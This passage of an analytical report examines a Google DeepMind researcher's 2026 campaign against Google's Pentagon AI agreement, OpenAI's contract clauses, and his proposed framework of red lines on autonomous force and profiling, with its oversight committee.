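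The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though many people believe it does, and it regulates autonomous weapons rather than banning them.

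A commander could launch a drone to hunt for enemy air-defence radars, after choosing a search area of 20 kilometres by 20 and the type of radar to look for. An hour later, the drone could find a radar and destroy it without anyone having looked at the target. Officials could decide that the commander exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Senior officials would normally have to review the weapon before the Pentagon developed it and again before fielding it, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. No general treaty bans the weapon itself, but the laws of war would still apply, so the commander could not send the drone somewhere it was likely to kill civilians out of proportion to the military gain.

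The directive is also only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In the January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his new strategy.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner objects partly to who interprets the law. He points out that independent legal experts had identified possible war crimes by the Pentagon, such as a second strike that targeted shipwrecked survivors of the first, and that the Pentagon insisted these actions were legal.

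### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post. It said the agreement protected the same two red lines that Hegseth had just punished Anthropic for insisting on. The clauses OpenAI then published help explain this apparent inconsistency.

Those clauses let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also require the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment and existing intelligence laws when it handles Americans' private information for intelligence work.

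Turner mentions that some analysts concluded this wording contains wide loopholes. The weapons clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so the radar-hunting drone would probably be allowed. The surveillance clause had the same weakness, because if buying location data was legal, so was profiling people with it.

After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language in early March that rules out the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This is a real improvement, and on a plain reading it covers the example of the anti-war marches. But because the language only rules out "intentional" surveillance, an agency could buy the same records to look for foreign spies and end up with profiles of the Americans in them.

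OpenAI also relied on protections outside the wording. It would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff in the work. Cloud-only access makes it hard to install a model inside a drone, but a model in a data centre can still choose targets and send the drone their coordinates. The filters may help less than they seem to, because a request to rank 10,000 phones by how suspicious their movements are looks much the same whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

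In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which the press later obtained, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had told the public "straight up lies". He was not neutral, as he had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor. Anthropic also had no way to see whether the Pentagon was keeping to Anthropic's own red lines, a weakness that OpenAI's technical measures at least tried to address.

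## How did Turner try to stop the deal from inside Google?

Turner's campaign began with another Google customer, the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. In January 2026, the department's officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner believed both had been peaceful, and after Pretti's death he looked into what Google sold to the department.

By his account, Microsoft and Amazon were more deeply involved than Google. But the department's inventory of its AI uses, posted on 28 January, listed Google among the suppliers of generative AI used to "improve the operational efficiency" of its work. Google also sold cloud services, through intermediaries such as ITC Federal, to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Google answered that immigration agents merely use commercially available services. This didn't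 satisfy Turner, who objected to Google serving ICE at all.

On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who, according to Turner's shorter article, had publicly called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful". At Dean's suggestion, he then emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian. In the email, reproduced in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner said he had no problem with Google working for lawful administrations of either party. He objected that ICE had gone well beyond its legal mandate, often denying people due process and detaining citizens in places with little or no legal oversight. He asked Google to stop working with ICE, and with the department more broadly, including through intermediaries.

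None of the three replied, Turner says. He went back to Dean and asked to have lunch, offering to come "any time, any place", and Dean agreed to one a few weeks later. Dean's post about Pretti is public, as is the department's inventory, but only the people involved can confirm the correspondence. Turner doesn't report that Google changed any of its business with the department. By the end of February, he was focused mostly on the Pentagon.

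### Why he relied on one person

According to Turner, Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he assumed its executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes. He didn't think that even 100 research engineers quitting would matter much to them. Pichai struck him as a businessman who wouldn't be moved by a speech about ethics. But AI teams depend heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace, so if about ten of them threatened to leave, it might affect the business enough for Pichai to listen. Turner then thought of Dean, and decided that a threat from him alone might be enough.

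Google gave up Project Maven under pressure from its staff in 2018, but organising had become harder since then, which may explain this pessimism about petitions. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest. She also thought layoffs had weakened tech workers' position generally. Google had also since seen from Anthropic's example how refusing the Pentagon might hurt a company.

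Turner also preferred one person to ten because Pichai could break up a group by persuading only some of its members to stay. In a footnote, Turner imagines several senior employees telling Pichai that they will leave if Google signs. Pichai can offer the more senior ones a $15 million retention bonus, and if a few accept, the others no longer know who is still serious. Each of them then decides that leaving alone would achieve nothing, and stays.

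Whether a group is more fragile than one person depends on how many of its members the plan needs. Suppose there are ten, and Pichai has a one-in-five chance of winning over each of them, independently of the rest. If all ten must hold firm, the plan survives about 11% of the time, compared with 80% for a plan that needs only one person. But if any six departures would be enough, the group plan survives about 97% of the time. Turner argues that the chances are not independent, because each person who accepts a bonus makes the next more likely to give in. That would lower the 97%, though it's hard to say by how much.

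A plan that relies on one person fails if that person doesn't want to do it. Pichai could also make an offer to one person as easily as to ten. Turner thought Dean would be hard to buy off, since he presumably had plenty of money already and any technology company would want to hire him.

Events in August suggest that Turner was right about Dean but perhaps too pessimistic about whether a group would stay together. When Dean and several colleagues decided to found their company, Pichai tried over multiple meetings to keep them, according to a news report that Turner quotes, and they left together anyway. However, they were leaving to do something they wanted to do, while people who resign over a principle have less to look forward to and might be easier to split up.

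Turner arranged some support for Dean. He says several senior employees signalled that they would also take a stand if Dean confronted Pichai. He doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check this or judge how firm the commitments were.

### The internal posts and the petition to Dean

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic changed the aim of the campaign. Turner read about it on 25 February, while he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). He asked the association's leaders for a public statement, but they never made one. At the same time, he started organising inside Google, because the press was reporting that Google was close to its own deal for classified work.

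On 26 February, Turner posted in Google DeepMind's internal channel for current events. He warned colleagues not to take comfort from the word "lawful", since the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill over 150 people off the coast of Venezuela. He thought most of them were probably fishermen. He asked how employees could help uphold Google's AI Principles, and called on the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". The post got more than 125 heart reactions.

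He kept posting, partly to make it harder for Google's leaders to stay silent and partly so that employees who disliked the contracts could see how many others did. As an ordinary research scientist, he felt it would be presumptuous to send senior people strategic advice, so he made his arguments in the channel, which he knew some of them read. After OpenAI announced its agreement, he explained the weaknesses of its safeguards, hoping that his colleagues would recognise similar wording if Google offered it to them. Later, some people hinted in the discussions that they would leave if Google signed.

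Turner understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted with a heart and contacted them privately about a petition.

Turner addressed the petition to Dean rather than Pichai. He reasoned that Dean already cared about the issue but might not see it as his to deal with, and that a petition could show him that the staff wanted him to take it on. The signers urged Dean to "do everything in your power" to prevent a deal that crossed certain red lines, which were the same as Anthropic's. The *New York Times* obtained the passage with this request, and Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* reprinted it.

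Turner says that about 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. The *New York Times* put the number at more than 100, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Both figures could be right if people were still signing when the newspaper went to press. The higher figure comes only from Turner.

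In a footnote to the petition, the organisers noted that many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world. They had left this out of the main request "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner now regrets the omission, because they gave away something they wanted before any negotiation started. In the Framework, his later proposal for contract terms and oversight, he asked for more protection for foreigners.

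Turner's petition was separate from an open letter that Google and OpenAI employees published the same week, addressed to the leaders of both companies. By the Thursday evening, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter, some anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). It had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Turner's petition was smaller and meant to stay inside Google. He told signers not to share it, and says he never spoke to journalists during the campaign, even off the record.

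### The amicus brief

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed their amicus brief within hours. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, did the legal work. Turner signed the brief, recruited colleagues and, encouraged by one of the organisers, asked Dean to sign too.

The signers, all acting in a personal capacity, argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled Anthropic's contract and bought from someone else, and that punishing the company would discourage open discussion of AI's risks. They also defended the red lines on technical grounds, writing that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*, 2026). They added that there are various ways to establish guardrails, but that they must be in place. So Dean publicly supported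 limits on both uses, without saying that Google should write them into its own contracts.

Dean's signature is the best documented result of Turner's campaign, though only Turner has described how it came about. He says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. The list of 37 names in Pascal's *Google & OpenAI employees* includes 18 people from Google, but it lists only 14 of them under Google DeepMind and the other four, including Dean, under Google. The number of signers had grown to nearly 50 by 23 March, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026).

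Some of the signers might have joined without Turner. Irpan (2026), another Google DeepMind researcher, explains his reasons in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. He thought the government was entitled to drop a contract it disliked, but that calling Anthropic a supply chain risk was "irrational and way too big of an overreach". He read the brief, broadly agreed with it, and signed, knowing that this might affect his career. He doesn't mention whether anybody recruited him.

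On 18 March the *New York Times* reported on Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. In the passages Turner quotes, two people familiar with the discussions said some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. A former official said Google employees' part in the brief had added to these concerns. Some in the administration worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then "bow out again".

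Turner concludes that his actions made the Pentagon warier. This is reasonable, especially because the coverage led with Dean's name. But the brief only added to officials' existing worry about Maven, and the evidence that it did comes from one anonymous former official.

He goes further and writes that the negotiations "hit a snag", partly because of the brief, but the passages he quotes describe only reluctance among some officials, not a delay. The Pentagon was expanding its work with Google that same week. On 10 March, the day after the filing, Bloomberg reported that Google would supply the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) noted. Seven weeks later, Google had a classified agreement too.

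It's also unclear whether a warier Pentagon helped Turner's cause. If officials had become nervous enough to choose other suppliers, he would have got what he wanted. But officials who expect a supplier to back out also have a reason to insist on a contract that gives it no say over how they use the product. Google reportedly accepted such terms in April. The brief may have led to them, but there is no evidence that it did, and the Pentagon had been demanding "any lawful use" from everyone since January.

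Turner also sent several memos to Google's lawyers, proposing that the company file a brief of its own. He argued that if Google didn't oppose the threat against Anthropic, the government could make the same threat in every future negotiation with Google. Google didn't file a brief, though Microsoft filed one asking the court to pause the designation.

### The memo predicting that Google would sign

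Throughout March, senior managers reassured Turner that Google's leaders cared about these issues too and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. There was some evidence for this, as Google had withdrawn from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest a month earlier, after an ethics review.

Turner wrote a memo, with many citations, on why he expected Google to give in. He pointed out that it had done so when much less was at stake. For example, it had voluntarily given ICE a student protester's account information without first notifying the student, which he says broke a promise in its terms of service. Google also had a large share of government contracts to protect, its AI Principles had become vague, and it was facing antitrust trouble with a Justice Department whose record he considered poor.

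He showed the memo to quite a few people. As far as he could tell, none of the senior employees changed their minds.

Turner, unlike the managers, correctly predicted what Google would do. His reasons are harder to check because nobody outside Google knows why Pichai decided as he did. Competition may also have mattered, although Turner doesn't mention it in his summary of the memo. By the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted similar terms. As Nolan observed, Google could therefore argue that it wasn't alone and that refusing would carry serious legal and business risks.

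### The lunch with Dean

Turner spent the week before the lunch preparing in case Dean agreed to confront Pichai. He had read an account of Hassabis's failed attempt to win independence for DeepMind, and concluded that any negotiation with Pichai would take persistence. He also expected Pichai to respond with vague promises. If Dean said he couldn't stay at Google after a bad deal, and Pichai asked what it would take to keep him, Dean would need something specific to ask for. Asking Pichai not to sign a bad deal would probably produce a contract that only looked better.

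Turner wrote the Framework, partly on vacation days. It gave Dean a central role because, as chief scientist, he would appoint the people who reviewed military contracts.

Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against supporting autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that anyone who kept the pledge would have to leave if Google accepted "all lawful use", so he didn't think he was asking Dean for a new commitment. He says he wanted to avoid manipulating Dean, and read at most one article about him so that he wouldn't unconsciously tailor his arguments to Dean's personality.

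On 17 March a friend drove Turner to Google's Gradient Canopy building in Mountain View. He had the Framework in his bag but was ready to abandon it if Dean, who knew far more about the company's affairs, had a better plan. Turner proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In the X thread accompanying *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner wrote instead that Dean "didn't champion the proposal".

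Turner doesn't say whether he asked Dean outright to threaten to resign, though he writes in his shorter article that he wanted him to. Dean may have refused, offered to work on the problem in another way, or made no promise. Turner says he expected the outcome but thought the odds were good enough to justify trying. He guesses that Dean never made the threat. If so, nobody tested the theory that losing one person could change Pichai's mind.

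### The message to Hassabis

Turner thought the chances of success were much lower without Dean, but he kept going because the possible benefits were large. He didn't expect Hassabis to resign over the deal, but hoped he might at least win some of the Framework's transparency measures, since Hassabis had once fought Google for an independent structure. During this search, Turner also learned that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the deal.

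For about a week, Turner tried to reach Hassabis through layers of management, then messaged him directly on 1 April. He described his proposed oversight as advisory and mentioned that a leading legal expert on the military use of AI had called the Framework "actually pretty good". Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff at Google DeepMind evaluate it.

Turner sent it to the senior staff and heard nothing. When he reminded them a few days later, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues. He met them about a week later, and they seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't get an answer for months. He went back to the senior staff, and one asked him to return with updates as the situation developed.

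He then pointed out that the Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until 8 July to accept the new terms. He told them he would accept it if they decided Hassabis shouldn't look at the Framework again, but he wanted them to make that decision. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read the message and didn't reply.

Turner's two accounts differ slightly on whether the Framework was evaluated. In the essay he calls it "unevaluated", while in the article he writes that junior staff gave it "an initial review". He says the senior people Hassabis had named never sent him an assessment, but allows that there may have been some legitimate complication he didn't know about.

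One possible explanation is that the policy staff treated the Framework as a proposal for Google's long-term rules, which could wait a few months, while Turner meant it as a counteroffer for negotiations already under way. They may also have known that other people were settling the terms and that an assessment would make no difference, or they may have wanted the matter to go away. Neither they nor Hassabis has given a public account. The first reports of the deal came only 26 days after Turner's message, so even a prompt review might have been too late to influence the contract.

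### The letter to Pichai and the news of the signing

On the weekend of 25 and 26 April, Turner heard rumours that a deal was close. He asked Dean whether he could help informally with anything Dean wanted done, and offered to work through the weekend.

He also signed a letter to Pichai that other employees had organised. More than 600 people from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions signed it, and more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents did so openly, according to IBTimes UK. The signatories warned that classified work could do "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business. They argued that, since nobody at Google could see what the Pentagon did on its secret networks, the only way to guarantee that the company had no part in serious harm was "to reject any classified workloads".

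The letter's demand was stricter than Turner's. The Framework would have let Google do classified work within limits, whereas the letter would have ruled out even harmless uses, such as translating captured documents. Turner didn't think this was the right limit, but he preferred it to having none.

The letter probably came too late to matter. The signers made it public on 27 April, and IBTimes UK reported that Google signed the agreement only hours later. A source also confirmed the agreement to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that about a thousand people had signed the letter by 4 May. That was far fewer than had protested against Maven, even though Google had since grown to nearly 200,000 employees. Google's management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.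 The organisers said that "Maven is not over" and promised to continue, The Next Web (2026) reported.

The same anonymous researcher supports Turner's claim that Google never announced the deal to its own employees. The researcher said many of them still didn't know about it a week later because the company had never clearly told them that it was negotiating a contract or had signed one. The memo about military partnerships didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

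Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," he wrote on X.

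## What restrictions did Turner propose, and could they have worked?

The Framework that Turner brought to his lunch with Dean consists of two rules on what governments may do with a company's AI, and a committee to check contracts against them. He later rewrote it so that any company selling both AI and cloud services could adopt it, and published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The published version covers every government, whereas the version he showed to senior Google staff covered only those in the Fourteen Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States and 13 allies.

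Much of the text consists of definitions because Turner expected Google Cloud to push deals through any loophole and the Pentagon to want no terms at all. He used a language model to help with the legal phrasing, and subject-matter experts suggested improvements to earlier drafts.

The rules apply to any government body that can investigate, detain or use force on people, from the Pentagon to a town police department. They don't apply to general cloud services such as storage. Google could therefore have kept renting ordinary computing power to ICE, although its business with ICE had helped start Turner's campaign.

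### Standard 1: human control over force

Under Standard 1, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets "unless appropriate human control is exercised over each specific engagement decision". An identifiable, legally accountable person must make an independent judgment about each attack, considering the nature of the target, the danger to noncombatants and the laws of war. The customer must also name a commander or official with overall responsibility for the system.

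Someone who merely clicks "approve" doesn't satisfy this requirement. If a system sends one officer 600 targets an hour, the officer has six seconds for each, and Turner's text rules out any system that works too fast for real human evaluation. But he set no minimum time per decision. Instead, the committee would weigh factors such as the number of recommendations per reviewer and the quality of the information. This avoids dictating procedures to the military, but it leaves the company's sales staff room to argue over what counts as real evaluation.

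The rule is much stricter than Directive 3000.09. The radar-hunting drone could comply with the directive, but it would break Standard 1 if the radar had a crew, because nobody would have judged that particular attack.

Turner's definition of force also includes non-lethal force, so a police robot that fires a stun gun needs the same human control as a missile. A company that supplies only one component, such as vehicle-recognition software, has the same obligations as one that supplies the whole targeting system. The Framework exempts logistics, planning, intelligence analysis that supports a human's decision, research that involves no real targets, and defences against incoming munitions. Cyber operations don't count as force unless they could foreseeably hurt someone physically.

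### Standard 2: no untargeted profiling

Standard 2 forbids using the company's AI to turn bulk data into "individualized profiles, threat assessments, risk scores, or predictive judgments" about people investigators haven't already singled out. An agency needs facts that give it a reason to investigate a particular person before it can use the AI this way, so it can't have a model search a database for people who look suspicious.

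The definitions deal with several weaknesses in existing law. Bulk data includes data that an agency buys from a broker. The rule applies as soon as the data enters a system where the company's AI processes it, even if the agency's policies don't call this "collection". Permission to examine a group, such as everyone from a certain country, doesn't count as identifying individuals, even when the agency knows all their names. An agency that used purchased location records to find everyone at two anti-war marches would therefore break the rule at the first step.

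US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and everyone on US soil, get extra protection. An agency can analyse one of them individually only with an order from a federal judge that names that person. The protection still applies if the agency picked up an American's data by accident while looking for foreign spies, a case that OpenAI's ban on "intentional" surveillance doesn't clearly cover.

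Turner's proposal requires a judge appointed under Article III of the Constitution or under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which excludes the state judges and federal magistrate judges who sign most American search warrants. A separate exemption for named people under "individualized legal authorization" probably covers ordinary warrants, but it fits badly with the judge requirement.

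For people outside the United States, the main ban still holds, but an agency may analyse specific people without a judge's approval if they are the subjects of lawful, authorised operations. In "areas of active armed conflict", it may also use AI to find people it didn't know about, if a human controls any later attack on them, as Standard 1 requires. Turner doesn't define such areas, so a government could claim, for example, that the waters off Venezuela were one.

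Some protections apply to everyone. The analysis must be proportionate to the security interest, and an agency may not begin it solely because of a person's religion, ethnicity, nationality or political expression. Before sustained analysis of anyone, a human must find grounds for it that don't come from the AI's output. In a footnote, Turner concedes that the moral case against profiling doesn't depend on nationality and attributes the unequal treatment to "political and legal realities".

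### The Review Body

A seven-member committee, the Defense AI Review Body, would judge whether contracts comply with the restrictions. The company's chief scientist would appoint its members. At least four would come from AI research teams, two from teams that work on defence or government sales, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a specialist in the laws of war. Turner gave the two government seats to Google Cloud to reduce its opposition, but the people in those seats would have to sit out reviews of their own teams' deals.

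Most contracts, such as those for translation or maintenance, would go ahead immediately, and the Review Body would look at them within 15 business days. It would review a contract before signing only if the work might involve targeting or profiling. It would have ten business days after receiving all the documents and could add another ten, so a review could take four weeks, though Turner describes the delay as capped at 10 days. If the Review Body missed the deadline, the company could sign.

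The Review Body can't block a contract. When it finds that one breaks a Standard, the chief scientist has two business days either to go ahead anyway or to pass the decision to the chief executive. Whoever overrides the finding must explain why in writing. If a majority of the Review Body still disagrees, the override is included in a yearly report to all the company's AI employees. The report gives the number of overrides and the level at which they were ordered, but no contract details.

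Any employee assigned to a government project could also ask whether it complies and get an answer within ten business days. If the answer showed that leadership had overridden a finding, the company couldn't require that employee to keep working on the project. This might put more pressure on executives than the yearly report, because the employees who find out are the ones the project needs.

The company could change or abolish the Review Body, but only after giving its AI employees 30 days' notice and telling them about any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of Google's quiet revision of its AI Principles in February 2025.

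The Framework lets the company retire a Standard if Congress passes binding rules on the same subject with independent enforcement, as long as the chief scientist and five of the seven members agree that the law is at least as protective.

### Audits and isolated networks

Under Turner's proposal, the company would not accept "all lawful use" as its standard. If a customer insisted on the phrase, the company would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful, and an auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. The company's ability to detect and stop a violation would depend on where its model runs, so Turner set different conditions for three deployment arrangements.

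| Where the model runs | What the company can do after delivery | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor use, update safeguards and suspend service within 72 hours | Anything that complies with the Standards |
| The customer's premises, with a permanent connection to the company | The same | The same |
| An isolated network | Refuse to renew the licence after 12 months | Approved tasks unrelated to targeting or profiling, such as translation and logistics |

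On an isolated network, the customer would get a model built for one task, and the company's researchers would try to remove its other abilities. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore them, but he says restoring them should be more trouble than getting a general model elsewhere.

This condition would have affected Google's business more than either Standard. The Pentagon wanted general-purpose models on its classified networks. If those networks have no connection to Google, as Turner believes, the Framework would have kept Gemini off them and let Google supply only something like a translation program.

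### Two invented requests

Suppose the US Navy wants Google's image-recognition software for a system to defend a port. Thirty drones and missiles might arrive within 90 seconds, so the system has to choose which to shoot down, and fire, without waiting for a person. The request passes Standard 1 because of the exemption for "automated defensive systems", which a footnote limits to systems that engage weapons, munitions or unmanned vehicles "actively in flight toward protected assets or personnel".

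The same footnote excludes using the Navy's system to destroy the trucks that launched the missiles. The trucks have crews, so a person would have to judge each strike.

Even the purely defensive version conflicts with the rules on isolated networks, which exclude any application involving "target selection", because the software has to choose which missile to shoot down. Read literally, the rules let Google supply the software only if the Navy keeps it connected to Google, and no navy wants a defence that depends on a link an enemy can jam. Turner cited missile defence as a use he meant to allow, so this is probably an oversight, and adding a line to the exemption would fix it.

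For the second request, suppose the police in an American city of 300,000 people buy location records, shopping histories and social media posts from a data broker. They want Google's AI to score every resident from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of joining a riot, so officers can visit the 500 highest scorers. Standard 2 explicitly forbids "risk scores", and the police have no prior facts about these residents as individuals. The plan would still be forbidden if the police bought the data legally and the city council approved the whole programme. Having an officer review the list wouldn't make the plan acceptable either, because the grounds for investigating each person have to come from somewhere other than the AI's output.

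The police could argue that Standard 2 doesn't cover their programme, because it doesn't restrict "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes". They could announce the programme on their website and call it crime prevention. The Review Body would probably reject this argument, since Turner lists predictive policing among the uses that it must examine before signing. But his instruction to resolve ambiguous cases in favour of coverage appears only under Standard 1, so an executive who wanted the contract could argue that it doesn't apply to Standard 2. If the police instead asked for a forecast of burglaries in each district, without any names, Standard 2 would allow it as aggregate analysis.

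### Would the Pentagon have refused?

Turner agrees that it would have. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic over two narrower red lines, and Turner was asking for protection for foreigners, access to the government's legal advice, and the ability to switch a model off. The last was close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic, and in September Katsas accepted a similar fear as grounds for calling a supplier a risk. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January memo, says the memo treats testing and contracting processes as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive.

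In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner replies that Google could then have walked away. He accepts that xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon, but thinks Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. This is possible, but OpenAI had announced its deal before Turner drafted the Framework, so by then OpenAI could have joined only by reopening its own agreement.

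He also thinks that a refusal by a company of Google's size would have encouraged the rest of the industry. That may be right, but Google could have refused without the Framework, a 25-page counteroffer. The Framework added specific terms to defend and some provisions to give away in bargaining. Turner included the Review Body's right to take a dispute to Alphabet's board partly so that opponents could strike it out.

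Several parts of the Framework didn't need the Pentagon's agreement. Google could have signed the contract the Pentagon wanted and still set up the Review Body, published the yearly report and let employees leave disputed projects. These measures were probably the most Turner could have achieved by April.

### Could auditors see classified work?

Two or three members of the Review Body would have top-secret clearance. They would inspect classified projects and give their colleagues an unclassified summary, such as whether a system meets the standard for human control and roughly why. If the others doubted the summary, they could appoint a second cleared reviewer. If secrecy prevented any monitoring, the company would decline the contract.

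The government grants clearances and decides who needs to see each programme, so it could refuse to admit the reviewers. Turner writes that the summaries are the company's own work and that the government has no authority to classify them, but the government could reply that a summary of secret information is itself secret. He partly anticipates this by giving a reviewer under such a threat an outside lawyer at the company's expense and letting the reviewer stay silent if the lawyer finds a real legal risk. Staying silent would protect the reviewer, but the Review Body would then learn nothing.

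A neutral auditor would face the same obstacle and have only the rights the contract provides. Lawfare noted that many of these deals are reportedly "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the government's main purchasing rules and include only the safeguards the two sides negotiate. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes that legislators create independent, security-cleared review bodies authorized to verify safeguards in classified systems. Such a body would have a much better chance than Google's own committee, because the Pentagon could not exclude it just by rejecting a clause.

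### Dependence on one executive, and the power to overrule

Turner made the chief scientist "the single root of trust" on purpose, since his plan already depended on Dean. He argues that the design assumes only that the chief scientist is reasonable for long enough to appoint the Review Body. After that, members serve fixed terms, and the chief scientist can remove one only by giving all the others a written explanation. If the chief scientist leaves, the power to appoint passes to the Review Body's chair.

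Dean's departure in August would have tested this clause within months. Under its text, the power does not return to the next chief scientist, so Pichai could not have gained control of the Review Body by choosing a compliant successor. The arrangement was weaker at the start because Turner had no second candidate with Dean's standing.

Even a well-staffed Review Body could lose every important argument. Turner concedes to Hassabis that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis, but replies that an executive with "a seat at the table" faces the same pressure while owning shares in the company, having friends among colleagues and being under no obligation to disclose anything. He presents the Framework as a way to make bad deals harder without preventing them.

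How much harder is uncertain. If Pichai overrode a finding against a Pentagon contract, most employees would learn up to a year later that he had overridden one finding, but not which contract it concerned. Even the number of overridden findings might provoke some protest, but Google had survived the April letter. The right to leave a disputed project would hurt Google more if the project depended on a few specialists.

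The rules would also have been company policy, like the AI Principles of 2018, and nobody outside Google could have enforced them. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* makes the same objection to Anthropic's restrictions, which a new chief executive or board might quietly revise. Turner's notice period would have prevented quiet revisions, but Google's leaders could still have changed any of the rules.

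Turner offered the company a legal reason to keep the system. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. He argued that a record of careful review would help an AI supplier defend itself in a similar case, and that having a company lawyer at every meeting would keep the discussions confidential. Google's lawyers might have had doubts, because a lawyer's presence doesn't automatically make a meeting confidential under US law, and a file showing that executives had overruled their own experts would be very useful to a plaintiff.

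### US rules in 2026

Turner asked readers how the Framework could inform legislation, and Congress was already working on the subject. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the draft would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. AI would be banned from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft incorporates much of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly co-wrote. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping lethal force under human authority.

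These rules resemble Standard 1, but they don't require a person to judge each attack. The radar-hunting drone could still comply if its operator could call it back. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The office that would test the weapons is part of the Pentagon, which has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. These rules would therefore probably not meet Turner's condition of independent enforcement, and Standard 1 would stay in force.

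The draft was still some way from becoming law in the autumn. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. A week later, on 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits.

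A federal contract clause on AI has been in force since 19 October. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause is meant to protect government data in large language models. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a supplier must tell the government within seven days if it makes a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. Neither account mentions any limit on autonomous weapons or profiling.

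In some ways the clause gives the government the powers that Turner wanted for the company. The government may test a model and stop using it at any time, and the clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it. The clause might also restrict the monitoring that his proposed enforcement depends on, because it protects records that reveal how the government works, which could include logs of an agency's questions to a model.

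GSA's March draft was closer to the Pentagon's position. It proposed a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies. GSA removed both in June and limited the licence to the work described in each contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The reactions in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) mostly concern data protection and a vague reference to "unsolicited ideological content". A supplier that wants red lines in a GSA contract still has to negotiate them, and the Pentagon can write its own contracts on other terms.

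## What does Google's classified agreement allow?

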